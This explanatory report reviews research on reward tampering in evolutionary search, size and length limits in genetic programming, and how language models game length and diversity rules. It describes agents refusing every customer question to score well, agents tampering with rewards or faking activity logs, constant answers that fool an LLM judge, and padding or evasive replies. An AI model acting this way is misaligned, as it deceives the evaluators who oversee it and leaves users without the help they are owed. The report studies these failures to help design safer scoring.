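| Algorithm | Rocks and Diamonds, task-specific | Rocks and Diamonds, generic | Tomato Watering, task-specific | Tomato Watering, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 93 | 0 | 11.22 | 8.94 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 | 13.17 | 8.32 |
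| MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 | 13.49 | 11.70 |

The two generic entries of 93 do not show that some runs failed. The test statistics that Nilsen reports imply that each quality-diversity method kept a perfect honest agent in eight of its ten generic runs, compared with all ten runs for the task-specific descriptor. The difference is not statistically significant, but ten runs per method are too few to rule out a real one.

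A median based on the best agent is also a poor measure of the rest of the population. In the task-specific runs of both quality-diversity methods, average fitness rose and the average hidden score fell from beginning to end as tampering spread. With generic descriptors, the average hidden score ended near −100 for novelty search with local competition and near −50 for MAP-Elites. NEAT's average was also about −50. By that measure, a typical agent from a diverse population was no more honest than one from NEAT's population, which had lost all its honest agents.

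The choice of descriptor mattered more in Tomato Watering. With the task-specific descriptor, the best agents from the quality-diversity methods came fairly close to the hidden score of 15 that direct training on that score achieves. With the generic descriptor, every agent in all ten final populations of novelty search with local competition ended up tampering. Those populations still had a median best hidden score of 8.32, because some plants are already watered at the start and take time to dry out. A score of 8 in this environment is therefore no evidence of honest work.

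Luck also inflates the Tomato Watering figures. Plants dry out at random, so an agent's score varies between episodes, and the highest score in a large population probably belongs to an agent that was both good and lucky. Rocks and Diamonds has no such randomness.

### Was it diversity that saved them?

The algorithms differed in how they replaced agents as well as in how they treated diversity. NEAT replaces most of its population every generation and keeps only a few of the fittest networks in each species. In MAP-Elites, an agent stays until a fitter one arrives in the same cell, and novelty search with local competition also replaces an agent only when a similar one does better. An honest agent found early is therefore much more likely to survive in either quality-diversity method, setting aside how well the descriptor works.

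MAP-Elites also had room for more agents than NEAT, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result. Its grid for Rocks and Diamonds had 10,000 cells, fifty times NEAT's population of 200, so an honest agent might survive simply because nothing pushed it out. The generic grid also had 10,000 cells, but the four movement counts must add up to 100, so fewer than 800 cells can ever be occupied if each covers a range of ten. MAP-Elites still kept a perfect honest agent in eight of ten runs with that grid.

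The reward formula suggests how the task-specific descriptor protected honest agents. The descriptor separates an agent that leaves only the diamond in the goal from one that leaves the diamond and all the rocks there. Tampering greatly raises the second agent's visible reward, because it turns three penalties into three rewards, but it adds almost nothing for the first agent, which has no penalties to reverse. Among agents that leave only the diamond in the goal, honest ones therefore rank at or near the top on visible reward.

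This suggests that a quality-diversity search can preserve honest agents if an honest agent scores highest among those its descriptor groups together. The fitness function may still rank agents wrongly across the whole population. For the support company, a descriptor based on the share of questions attempted would meet this condition if agents that attempt every question can raise their scores only by answering better. A descriptor based on politeness would not meet it, because a polite agent that refuses questions would displace a polite honest one.

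Tomato Watering meets the condition less well. An agent that waters 20 plants and then stands on the tampering square earns more than an honest agent that waters 20 plants and visits the same number of squares. If both fall into the same cell, MAP-Elites keeps the tamperer. Honest agents are safe only in cells where the watering count is so high that an agent has no time left to tamper. The search therefore has to find very capable agents before it can protect honest ones, and in Nilsen's experiments it did not reliably find the best agents.

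### When cheating is the easy option

Nilsen attributes much of the difference between the tasks to how hard it is to cheat. In Rocks and Diamonds, the honest solution is simpler than tampering. An honest agent that collects 93 points in 100 steps places the diamond by about the eighth move, whereas the highest-scoring tamperer has to visit a switch and then push four objects into the goal. The search can therefore find and store honest agents before capable tamperers appear.

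To tamper in Tomato Watering, the agent only has to walk to one square and stay there. Every algorithm except novelty search found this reward maximum within its first 100 evaluations out of a million. Watering well requires a network that reacts to small changes in what it observes, and such a network has to evolve through many cruder versions. Because tampering is so easy, there is little selection pressure towards those versions, and they compete with tamperers from the start. Nilsen suggests that the search may therefore miss them.

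Trivial policies resemble the tampering square much more than the rock switch, because refusing takes one line of prompt, while answering customers correctly takes knowledge, judgement and probably several useful tools. The Tomato Watering results are therefore a better guide than the rock switch results to what a diversity penalty would do for the support company, but they are also less encouraging. With a generic descriptor, one quality-diversity method produced only tamperers, and the other kept no agent with a high hidden score.

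The company may be in a better position than this comparison suggests because it starts from a capable language model. Nilsen's networks began with random connections and had to evolve even the ability to walk to a plant. A language model can answer many questions before evolution begins, so honest agents would be present from the first generation, as they are in the support example. The search would then have to preserve them, which is closer to the task in Rocks and Diamonds, although agents could still refuse from the start. Nilsen's networks are also small, with four possible moves, and Nilsen describes the environments only as "minimal safety checks".

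### How much did the designer already know?

The Rocks and Diamonds descriptor records where four objects ended up and leaves out the switches. That is a natural choice for a task about moving objects, and the designer did not need to know that tampering was possible to make it. This is the best evidence that a descriptor can protect against a cheat nobody has anticipated.

One of the two measurements in the Tomato Watering descriptor is the number of plants the agent really watered, which is very close to what the hidden score measures. If a company could count real waterings reliably, it could reward them directly and would not need the visible reward that the tampering square exploits. Nilsen concedes that this measurement might be "unrealistically task-specific", but argues that someone supervising a real watering robot would naturally look at it.

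Comparing the two descriptors gives a rough idea of how much that knowledge helped. For novelty search with local competition, replacing the descriptor that used it with a plain record of actions lowered the median best hidden score from 13.17 to 8.32, the level reached when every agent tampers. For MAP-Elites, the score fell less, from 13.49 to 11.70. That result is harder to interpret because the two grids differed in their number of cells as well as in what they measured, and a larger grid gives more chances of a lucky score.

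Generic descriptors fail when there are too many ways for agents to differ. With four possible moves at each of 100 steps, there are about 10^60 action sequences, so a search that rewards unusual ones will never run out. Agents can take many different routes to the tampering square, and all of them count as novel. The same problem arises in the maze without outer walls. In Rocks and Diamonds, generic novelty search found honest agents in some runs between 200,000 and 400,000 evaluations, then lost them, presumably because it rewarded them no more than any other new behaviour.

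A large descriptor can still work if behaviours that differ on it also tend to differ in ways that matter for the task. Novelty search, for example, has consistently solved a maze with a descriptor of 400 numbers. Generic descriptors can even have an advantage when many routes lead to an honest result. In Rocks and Diamonds, the task-specific grid allowed only one agent per group of final arrangements, so few honest agents could fit. The generic versions had a denser cluster of honest agents because different sequences of moves could put the diamond in the goal.

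Learning the descriptor from data might reduce the need for human knowledge. A program would use recordings of many agents to derive a short list of measurements that captures how they differ. Nilsen proposes testing this against reward tampering but did not do so. In a case like Tomato Watering, if most of the recordings show agents tampering, the learned measurements may mainly distinguish between ways of reaching the tampering square. Good examples of honest behaviour would help, but someone would have to supply or recognise them.

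Agents can also game the descriptor. Nilsen points out that an agent able to change its reward might also be able to change the record of its behaviour. It could then tamper in whichever way earns the most reward and still look novel enough to keep its place. The grid agents could not do this, but an agent that writes its own activity log or reports how many questions it attempted might be able to.

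### Finding the honest agent afterwards

Nilsen used the environment's hidden score to tell that honest agents had survived. A company evolving support agents has no such score, and it can't find an honest agent by picking the one with the highest visible reward, just as that method fails among refusers. In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, any agent with more than 93 points has tampered.

In a follow-up to these experiments, the experimenters supposed that someone had deployed the highest scorer, discovered that it cheated, and wanted a replacement without running the whole search again. They ranked the agents from the quality-diversity runs by visible reward and worked down the list, discarding cheats, until they reached a safe agent. They found one in every population. But they counted an agent as safe if its hidden score equalled its visible reward in three evaluations, so the procedure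 still relied on the hidden score to recognise cheating.

In practice, a human reviewer or a separate test would have to take its place, and small errors add up. Suppose 100 tamperers rank above the best honest agent, and the reviewer misses one cheat in a hundred. The chance that the reviewer accepts a tamperer before reaching the honest agent is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. This chance rises with the number of high-scoring cheats, and a quality-diversity search is designed to collect the best agent of each kind its descriptor distinguishes, including each kind of cheat.

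The equality test also doesn't measure whether an agent is useful. An agent that stands still in Rocks and Diamonds has a visible reward of 0 and a hidden score of 0, so it passes. Ranking by visible reward means the reviewer sees better honest agents first, if the search has kept any. Otherwise, the first agent to pass may do nothing.

As with the share of questions attempted, the descriptor makes the desired outcome faster to find. Someone who wants the diamond in the goal and the rocks outside can go straight to the cells with that arrangement. The archive is most useful when the designer recognises the right outcome only after seeing the alternatives, or discovers a cheat after a search that is impractical to repeat.

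## How do length limits work, and can they create trivial solutions?

A diversity penalty depends on a good behaviour descriptor, and choosing one takes some knowledge of the task. A length constraint is easier to design because it only requires counting the parts of a program or the words in an answer. But an agent can become shorter without becoming better at its task. If the score rewards brevity, the search can raise fitness simply by shortening agents, and the shortest agents are often trivial.

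Nearly all the evidence on length limits comes from genetic programming, where a program is usually a tree. Each *node* of the tree holds an operation, an input or a constant, and the number of nodes is the program's size. The smallest program has one node and returns either one input unchanged or the same number every time, which makes it equivalent to the agent that refuses every request.

### Why evolved programs grow

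Soule, Foster and Dickinson (1996), in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, compared two ways of controlling bloat. When they removed code that had no function, the programs still grew, mostly by adding code that never ran but would have had an effect if it had. Only a penalty on longer programs limited their size.

The protection that junk code gives a program's offspring is one possible cause of bloat. Another is *crossover*, which swaps randomly chosen branches between two parents. Crossover produces many very short programs, which usually score badly. Selection removes them, so the survivors are larger on average than the programs that crossover produced, and this repeats each generation. Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact of population size on code growth in GP*, point out that this theory assumes short programs are unfit without explaining what that means.

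The assumption that short programs are unfit fails if a trivial program scores well or if the search rewards smallness for its own sake. Crossover still produces short programs, but selection now keeps them. The process that otherwise causes bloat can therefore fill the population with tiny programs.

Bloat is still worth preventing because large programs take too long to run and researchers expect them to do worse than compact ones on new data. Badran and Rockett (2010) give these two usual objections in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*.

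### How the limits differ

A *hard cap* forbids programs above a set size. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, for example, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) replace any offspring that has more than 100 nodes with a copy of its parent. A cap doesn't change how the programs below it are ranked. It is hard to set because nobody can tell beforehand how large a good solution has to be, so users usually find a workable cap by repeating the run. A cap can also make average program size rise faster for the first 10 or 15 generations, because it makes crossover produce short programs more often and selection then removes them.

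*Linear parsimony pressure* charges for every node:

adjusted fitness = *f* − *c* × size

Here *f* is the raw fitness and *c* is the penalty per node, which the experimenter chooses. *Lexicographic parsimony pressure* has no such weight. It compares programs by fitness and uses size only to break ties, in favour of the smaller program.

Luke and Panait, who proposed the lexicographic rule, later compared many of these methods in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006). They combined each method with a cap on tree depth, and report that a cap and a penalty together generally work better than either alone. Badran and Rockett conclude from this comparison that both kinds of parsimony pressure have a weakness. Finding a good value of *c* takes experiments, and the lexicographic rule has little effect when few programs have exactly the same fitness, because size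 then rarely decides the outcome.

Many researchers instead make size a second objective beside accuracy, as others do with diversity. The search favours programs that no other program dominates on these two measures. This method also needs no weight to trade size against accuracy, and returns a range of programs, from small and less accurate to large and more accurate.

A *one-sided budget* ignores length up to a set amount and penalises only the excess. One version multiplies the score:

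adjusted score = score × (1 − 0.5 × excess)

The excess is the fraction by which the length exceeds the budget, so a program twice as long as the budget has an excess of 1 and loses half its score. Lark, a recent system that evolves language-model agents, uses a budget of this general form. A *two-sided band* sets a minimum length as well as a maximum.

To compare these rules, suppose a 61-node program scores 0.8 and a one-node program scores 0.5. The one-node program might answer "yes" every time on a test where "yes" is right half the time.

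| Limit | When does the one-node program win? |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | When the cap is below 61 nodes |
| Linear pressure | When *c* is above 0.005 |
| Lexicographic preference | Never, because the scores differ |
| Size as a second objective | Never, but neither program dominates the other, so both survive |
| One-sided budget, as above | When the budget is below 35 nodes |
| Two-sided band | When the band excludes 61 nodes and junk code brings the small program up to the minimum |

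### When a charge for size favours doing nothing

The figure for linear pressure comes from setting the two adjusted scores equal. The larger program scores 0.8 − 61*c* and the one-node program scores 0.5 − *c*, so the one-node program scores higher once *c* exceeds 0.3/60, or 0.005. Even a penalty of 0.01 per node leaves the useful program with 0.19 and the useless one with 0.49.

A smaller length penalty can still do harm earlier in the search. Suppose *c* is 0.003. The finished program then has an adjusted score of 0.617, compared with 0.497 for the one-node program. But evolution has to build the finished program in stages, and a half-built version with 31 nodes might score only 0.55 before the penalty and 0.457 after it, which is below the one-node program's score. The penalty has therefore made the one-node program a local optimum, which can keep evolution from reaching the finished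 program even though that program has the highest adjusted score.

Whether a population gets past this point is partly luck, which would explain why some populations fail under parsimony pressure while others succeed. The pressure often lowers average performance in genetic programming, and *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) traces the poor averages to "failed" populations that overshadow the successful ones. Suppose ten runs without pressure all reach 0.85, while seven of ten runs with pressure reach 0.9 and three get stuck at 0.5. The pressure lowers the average to 0.78 even though it helped in most runs. It is therefore worth using when an experimenter can do ten runs and keep the best, but not when there is only time for one.

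The 1998 paper also offers a partial warning sign, the relationship between size and performance within a population. The example suggests why this is informative. Fitness rises by 0.3 over the 60 nodes between the one-node and the 61-node program, or 0.005 per node, which is exactly the size penalty at which the two programs score equally. When performance rises with size more slowly than the penalty does, selection favours smaller programs.

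The same arithmetic applies to the support agents. Suppose the company fixes its grader so that honest agents score 0.8 and refusers 0.5. To discourage rambling answers, it then applies the one-sided budget, set at 200 *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write). An honest answer of 400 tokens is twice the budget, so its score falls to 0.4, below that of a refusal. An honest answer of 300 tokens has an excess of 0.5 and scores 0.6, which still beats a refusal. At 350 tokens, an honest answer and a refusal score the same.

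So the grader ranks honest work first, but the length rule reverses that ranking for any answer that needs more than 350 tokens. If every question needed 400 tokens, agents that refuse every question would take over. Suppose instead that half the questions need no more than 200 tokens and half need 400, and that the company scores each reply separately. An agent that answers everything averages 0.6, one that refuses everything averages 0.5, and one that answers only the short questions averages 0.65. This last agent would look competent in most transcripts while turning away every customer with a complicated problem.

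The company could avoid this by setting the budget to fit the longest answer an honest agent needs, or by capping the penalty. An honest score of 0.8 stays above 0.5 if the penalty is always less than 0.3. Both solutions require some idea of what honest work looks like, as a good behaviour descriptor does. A minimum length would do little, because a language model can pad a refusal to any length.

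### The dispute over population collapse

Making size a second objective can protect trivial programs. No program is smaller than one node, so the most accurate one-node program can never be dominated, however poor its answers are. The method still seems safer than penalising size in one respect, since it has no weight that could rank a useless program above a useful one.

De Jong, Watson and Pollack (2001), the first experimenters to study the problem, combined size control with diversity. In *Reducing Bloat and Promoting Diversity using Multi-Objective Methods*, they added small size and diversity to fitness as objectives and selected only programs that no other dominated. They tested the method on parity problems, in which a program must determine whether an even number of its inputs are 1. With three, four and five inputs, the method found solutions more efficiently than basic genetic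 programming had in published results, and the solutions were as small as they believed possible. The programs examined during the search also stayed small.

Two years later, de Jong and Pollack (2003), in *Multi-Objective Methods for Tree Size Control*, compared the approach with genetic programming that had no size control on six-input parity, an 11-input switching problem and a formula-fitting problem. On all three, the approach greatly reduced bloat and reached better fitness for the same amount of computing. They recommended it as an adequate form of size control "when combined with diversity maintenance". In their runs with crossover alone, the population had quickly collapsed into one-node programs. They reasoned that reducing errors is much harder than reducing size, because it takes real discoveries, while size can be reduced just by choosing smaller programs.

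Parity makes that imbalance extreme. If a program ignores even one input, flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the program's answer, so the program is right in exactly half of all cases. When each operation takes two inputs, a program needs at least 11 nodes to use all six inputs (six for the inputs and five for the operations). Every smaller program scores exactly one half, so a one-node program dominates every larger program with fewer than 11 nodes. Even the lexicographic rule would favour one-node programs here, because so many programs tie.

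Badran and Rockett had used size as a second objective for years without any diversity mechanism and without seeing a collapse. Reviewers nevertheless kept telling them that the method did not work, usually citing de Jong and Pollack. They went back to the 2003 experiments and found that two things had changed at once:

| Series | Crossover | Mutation | Diversity mechanism | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
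| 1 | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Based on behaviour | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Based on behaviour and on program structure | No |

No series had mutation without a diversity mechanism, so the experiments could not show which of the two had prevented the collapse. Badran and Rockett tested the missing combination on six-input parity with populations of 100. With crossover alone, the population collapsed in all of many tens of runs, within about ten generations for one type of crossover. When they added only mutation, no population collapsed. They got the same result on four classification data sets, three of them medical.

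Badran and Rockett's results show that a population under size pressure can avoid collapse without an explicit diversity mechanism. But they used an unusually large amount of mutation, so mutation may not work as a general safeguard.

### What mutation was doing

One-node programs arise when crossover replaces all of one parent with a single node from the other. Crossover between two one-node parents can produce only more one-node programs. Mutation breaks this cycle by replacing a random branch with a new, randomly generated one. The only branch in a one-node program is the whole program, so mutation always makes it larger.

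Badran and Rockett confirmed this by restricting where mutation could act. The population did not collapse when mutation could replace only whole programs, but it collapsed rapidly when mutation could replace anything except whole programs.

They had also applied mutation to every offspring, including every one-node child. At mutation probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the populations partly collapsed, with a smaller share of one-node programs at higher probabilities. Badran and Rockett's earlier paper, *The roles of diversity preservation and mutation in preventing population collapse* (2007), states that to prevent collapse, mutation must enlarge programs on average in each generation, balancing the pressure that shrinks them. Mutation prevented collapse in these experiments partly by directly counteracting the size objective.

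Badran and Rockett found that a minimum program size, used without mutation, did not prevent the population from collapsing to a single size, although it should have worked as well as mutation if mutation helps mainly by removing tiny programs. They rejected any offspring below a minimum depth and repeated the crossover until it produced one that was deep enough. In every case the whole population collapsed to exactly the minimum. With a minimum depth of 5, the final population contained only programs of depth 5. This is the closest genetic programming has to a test of the lower limit of a two-sided length band. Some of those programs might solve the task if the minimum happened to suit it, but the search had stopped exploring other sizes.

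Most of the evidence suggests that diversity mechanisms work poorly without mutation. The 2007 paper reports that a mechanism based on program structure did not prevent collapse. The 2010 experiments used SPEA2, a widely used method that stores undominated programs in an archive and, once the archive is full, discards those closest to others in error and size. Without mutation, about half of the archive (48 or 55 per cent, depending on the type of crossover) consisted of one-node programs. Copies of only about five different programs typically filled all 100 places. Badran and Rockett's explanation is that SPEA2 begins to preserve diversity only when the archive is full, and by then little diversity remains.

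They did not test the behaviour-based mechanism from the 2003 experiments without mutation, which they regarded as a side issue. So they showed that de Jong and Pollack's diversity mechanism was unnecessary when every offspring mutated, but not that it would have failed without mutation.

Their definition of collapse is also narrow, because it counts only one-node programs. In one configuration on a liver-disease data set, the average program had just over three nodes, enough for one operation on two inputs. Most of these programs must have been close to trivial, but the population had not collapsed by that definition. Inserting larger random branches raised the average to 14 nodes, but also raised the time per run from about 10 seconds to about 14 minutes.

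### Why small programs persist

Liu and colleagues later ran experiments with a more typical amount of mutation, applying it to only 10 per cent of offspring. They evolved populations of 500 formulas to fit a standard data set called Airfoil. To optimise both accuracy and size, they used NSGA-II, the most common method for searching with several objectives. In 30 runs, small formulas took over most of the population within a few generations. Their share later shrank, but one-node formulas always made up more than 30 per cent of the population, and formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly ever appeared.

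Liu and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that mutation is enough. Their results are more consistent with Badran and Rockett's than that suggests, since Badran and Rockett also saw partial collapse when they mutated only some of the offspring. Liu's populations did recover, though very slowly, so "collapse" is too strong a word, but the effect on the search was still severe.

NSGA-II contributes to the problem by letting copies of a program survive together. Two identical programs do not dominate each other, because neither is better on any objective. If the best one-node program is undominated, so is every copy of it, and NSGA-II gives them all priority when choosing survivors. Good small programs are easy to find, so their copies multiply before the search finds any good large ones.

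This does more harm because small programs are worse parents than large ones, as Liu and colleagues found. They ran ordinary genetic programming 100 times under different size limits, selecting on accuracy alone, to collect accurate programs of many sizes. For each size, they repeatedly picked a program at random, made one offspring from it, and checked whether the offspring was more accurate than 90 per cent of the collected programs. Large parents produced offspring this accurate much more often than small parents did, by both mutation and crossover. In crossover, the parent that supplied most of the offspring's code had to be large, but the size of the other parent, which donated a branch, made little difference.

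A population full of one-node programs therefore has few useful parents as well as few useful programs. Liu and colleagues call this *evolvability degeneration*. They suggest that it could occur wherever one objective is much easier to improve than the other. Here, size is easier to improve than accuracy, because deleting random parts makes a program smaller but almost never more accurate.

Trivial prompts may not be as bad as parents as trivial formulas are. Random mutation has almost no chance of turning a one-node formula into a good 40-node formula in one step, but a language model given "Decline every request" and a description of the task can write a complete, honest prompt at once. Size pressure could still favour the refusing prompt over its honest offspring, but the supply of honest offspring might not run out as it does in genetic programming.

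### Limiting the copies instead of the size

Liu and colleagues' remedy, *evoNSGA-II*, keeps both objectives but limits how many programs of each size can survive. Each generation, it calculates how often parents of each size produced offspring more accurate than the population's median, then divides the places in the next generation in proportion to those success rates. If the rates were 2 per cent for one-node parents, 8 per cent for five-node parents and 10 per cent for ten-node parents, a population of 1,000 would have room for 100, 400 and 500 programs of those sizes. If there are too few programs of some size to fill its quota, the method goes through the candidates again until the population is full.

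Liu and colleagues compared evoNSGA-II with seven other methods on ten data sets, with 30 runs of each. Their measure combined the accuracy and size of the best programs each run found. On the training data, evoNSGA-II did significantly better in 64 of the 70 comparisons and worse in one. On unseen data, it did better in 50 and worse in one. On Airfoil, it was the only method that reliably found accurate programs with more than about 30 nodes.

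The method closest to evoNSGA-II in performance was a much simpler diversity penalty, which gives duplicate programs the lowest priority for survival. On the training data, evoNSGA-II was significantly better than the penalty on four data sets and worse on one, with no significant difference on the other five. With populations of 5,000 and the best settings for each method, evoNSGA-II was better on six and worse on none, probably because a larger population gives better estimates of the success rates. Still, penalising duplicates achieved most of the gain over plain NSGA-II. On Airfoil it raised the training measure from 0.652 to 0.780, compared with 0.799 for evoNSGA-II, and its average was higher than plain NSGA-II's on all ten data sets.

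This is the best classical evidence that size pressure and a diversity penalty can work together, and the size objective may be part of the reason they do. A trivial program can escape a penalty on duplicates only by looking different from its copies. Disguising a formula, for example by adding zero, requires extra nodes, so the plain version dominates the disguised one. Refusals in ordinary language avoid this problem because there are many equally short ways to say no.

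Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Size Diversity for Symbolic Regression Problem*, go further and drop the preference for small programs. Their second objective is to minimise how crowded each program's size is, which makes it a diversity penalty with program size as the behaviour descriptor. For a program of size *s*, they count the programs whose size is within two nodes of *s* and divide by five, the number of sizes in that range. If 300 programs have between one and three nodes, each one-node program has a crowding value of 60. A 40-node program with no others within two nodes of its size has a value of 0.2.

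On seven data sets, with 30 runs on each, the method gave much more accurate programs than NSGA-II with the ordinary size objective. Its average error on unseen Airfoil data was 0.280, against 0.574. The contrast was plainest on a data set from Dow Chemical, where the most accurate programs from plain NSGA-II averaged only three nodes and an error of 0.871. Zhang and colleagues had scaled the data so that predicting the average every time would give an error of about 1, which means that these programs had barely improved on a constant answer. The new method's error there was 0.449. (The averages leave out any result with an error above 1, so they say little about how often each method failed completely.)

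The gain in accuracy came with much larger programs. The best averaged between 62 and 93 nodes, compared with three to nine for plain NSGA-II. Ordinary genetic programming, which selected on accuracy alone, produced programs of 82 to 98 nodes, and on one data set its programs were slightly smaller than those of the new method. Crowding also partly protects trivial programs, because a one-node formula padded with useless code to a rare size has few neighbours and is hard to dominate.

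A hard cap of 100 nodes kept these programs from growing further. Liu and colleagues used the same cap, and they acknowledge that evoNSGA-II does nothing else to prevent bloat and might produce ever larger programs without it. An upper limit on program size is therefore a reasonable defence against bloat, as long as a genuine solution fits within it. Rewarding programs for being even smaller is riskier, because it can fill the population with the trivial programs that the designer wanted to avoid, unless heavy mutation or a limit on copies counteracts it.

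## Can a language model satisfy a length or diversity rule without doing the task?

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning or from benchmarks that score finished models, not from evolving populations. Reinforcement learning scores each answer a model produces and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A padded or empty answer that scores well in training would also earn high fitness in an evolutionary search, because the weakness lies in the score rather than the optimiser. These studies are therefore a good guide to the easy ways of satisfying a rule, but less useful for predicting how quickly evolution would find them.

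The six training studies below all use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above the group's average. In this respect, GRPO resembles selection. In most of these studies, diversity means differences among one model's answers, whereas a diversity penalty in evolution compares different agents.

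### A constant answer at the top of a leaderboard

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the instruction. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a reference model and picks the better one. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if length gave no advantage.

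They first used ChatGPT to write persuasive texts, such as assurances that the answer met every criterion, but these won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. They then wrote a text by hand that confused the judge about which answers it was comparing. Finally, they improved this text by random search, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.

| Entry on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
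|---|---|---|
| Best verified model at the time | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Best community entry at the time | 77.6% | 78.5% |
| Constant answer, written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant answer, after random search | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The length correction added 17 and 10 points to the two constant answers, but only 6 points and 1 point to the other entries. Zheng and colleagues attribute the constant answers' larger gains to their shortness. But being short was not enough to win, since the persuasive texts were also short and failed even with the correction. The constant answers won by confusing the judge, and the correction raised their scores further. It put the higher-scoring one clearly ahead of the best community entry, although the two were almost level on the raw score.

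Keeping the test questions secret did not help either. The random search used ten instructions from a public data set, and the text it produced still worked on AlpacaEval's own instructions. Hidden questions can expose a model that has memorised answers, but a constant answer does not depend on the questions.

Random search of this kind is close to evolution with a population of one. When Zheng and colleagues used it on this benchmark to optimise a string of text without the handwritten part, it failed, which suggests that blind mutation would rarely discover such a trick. But if one agent in a population already had it, selection would keep it and mutation could improve it. The win rates come from a 2023 judge, so they don't measure how easily someone could fool a current one.

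### Padding and brevity

A model can pad its answers when longer ones get more reward, even if the reward does not measure length directly. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems and gave it a bonus for answers that differed from its other answers to the same problem. When every answer was eligible for the bonus, answers became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A longer answer has more room for wording and formulas that the other answers lack, so padding was an easy way to make answers differ.

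A model can also learn to shorten its answers when length isn't rewarded. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images, many of them mathematical. The accuracy reward rose during training while the answers became steadily shorter, and many were incomplete. They attribute this to the model learning to give very short answers that were only sometimes right. A lucky guess receives the same accuracy reward as a worked solution, so a model can skip the working if guessing succeeds often enough.

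Their remedy is a minimum length that applies only to wrong answers. It penalises any wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest correct answer to the same question, up to a maximum penalty. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, and the three correct ones have 120, 150 and 200 words. A wrong answer of 40 words is penalised for being 80 words too short, but a wrong answer of 130 words is not.

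This rule uses the correct answers to each question to set how long an honest answer should be, whereas a fixed length budget requires a guess. The penalty stopped the decline in length but had mixed effects on test scores. On two visual mathematics benchmarks, the MathVerse score rose from 41.88 to 44.52 and the MATH-Vision score fell from 25.92 to 24.08.

In at least two situations, a model can satisfy the length rule without solving the problem. First, a refusal padded to 120 words would escape the penalty in the example above, though it would still get no reward for accuracy. Second, if no answer in the group is correct, there is no correct answer whose length can be used for comparison, so the rule presumably penalises nothing. Very short answers would then go unpenalised on the hardest questions, where the model loses least by guessing or refusing.

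The rule also depends on which answers the grader marks correct. The support company's original grader counts most refusals as error-free, so a four-word refusal would be the shortest "correct" answer in its group, and the minimum length would drop to four words.

### When shorter answers are not emptier

Falling length is a warning sign, but some answers become shorter because they leave out things that were better left unsaid. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained agents to negotiate and make requests on a user's behalf without revealing information that the other side could exploit. An agent trying to rent a flat, for example, should not tell the landlord the most its user can pay. The reward for a reply was:

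reward = utility − 0.5 × leakage

Utility measures progress towards the user's goal, and leakage measures how much exploitable information the other side could recover. Both run from 0 to 1.

A model can avoid all leakage under this reward by saying nothing, but an empty reply also has no utility, so it scores 0. One of the untrained models averaged 0.52 for utility and 0.58 for leakage, which gives it a reward of about 0.24, so engaging with the other side scored higher than silence. If the weight on leakage had been above 0.91 instead of 0.5, silence would have scored higher than the untrained model. The weight matters for the same reason that the penalty per node matters in genetic programming.

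Between the first and last checkpoints that Huang and colleagues examined, mean reply length fell from 113 to 92 words. They classed a reply as suspected evasion if it leaked nothing and had a utility of 0.33 or less. Such replies stayed rare, though their share rose from 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. Among the remaining replies, average utility rose from 0.538 to 0.607. Most of the shortening therefore came from replies that were still useful.

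After Huang and colleagues trained models to write stories, the models' median reply fell from 116 to 62 words and utility dropped by 6.7 to 8.1 points out of 100. The share of replies with no leakage and low utility rose from 0.5 to 19.6 per cent. The models' average reward still went up, from 0.24 to between 0.33 and 0.35, because they leaked less. They were not gaming this reward, since story training had not aimed at it. But an evolutionary search that used this reward to compare them with the untrained model would have kept the story-trained models, even though they were less useful.

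The agents trained directly on the reward reached 0.50, well above the story-trained models. Brief evasion was therefore at worst a local optimum. It scored higher than the untrained model's behaviour but lower than careful engagement, which the agents learned through training.

In a second task from the same study, agents had to choose between options and give reasons, and a judge scored how well the evidence supported each reason. The support score was the average over the reasons given, so an agent could raise it by dropping its weakest reasons. After training, agents gave fewer reasons, and between 15 and 23 per cent of replies contained only one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement came from saying less, although they also found that the agents had become better at choosing evidence. Averaging a score over claims encourages this behaviour with or without a length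 limit.

### Longer questions that look more varied

Padding can also make a model look more diverse. *R-Zero* trains a model without human data, starting with two copies of it. A "challenger" writes questions and a "solver" answers them. Nobody supplies correct answers, so the solver's most common answer counts as right. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which should produce questions that are neither trivial nor impossible.

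Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, compared R-Zero with their own variant, R-Few. They measured the diversity of the challenger's questions using pairs of adjacent words. R-Zero's diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then started to rise. The rise coincided with a large increase in question length, so the score alone does not show that the challenger had recovered.

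Longer questions contain more pairs of adjacent words, so they have more chances to include new ones. Ten 20-word questions can contain at most 190 different pairs, while ten 200-word questions can contain 1,990. Yu and colleagues conclude that diversity rose largely because the questions got longer. They base this on length and diversity rising together, but recalculating diversity on samples of equal length would have tested it more directly.

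R-Zero and R-Few both include a penalty for repeated questions in their rewards, so the penalty cannot explain why R-Few's diversity and question length stayed stable. R-Zero's diversity collapsed despite the penalty. Longer questions may have helped the challenger avoid it by making similar questions look less alike, but the comparison does not test this.

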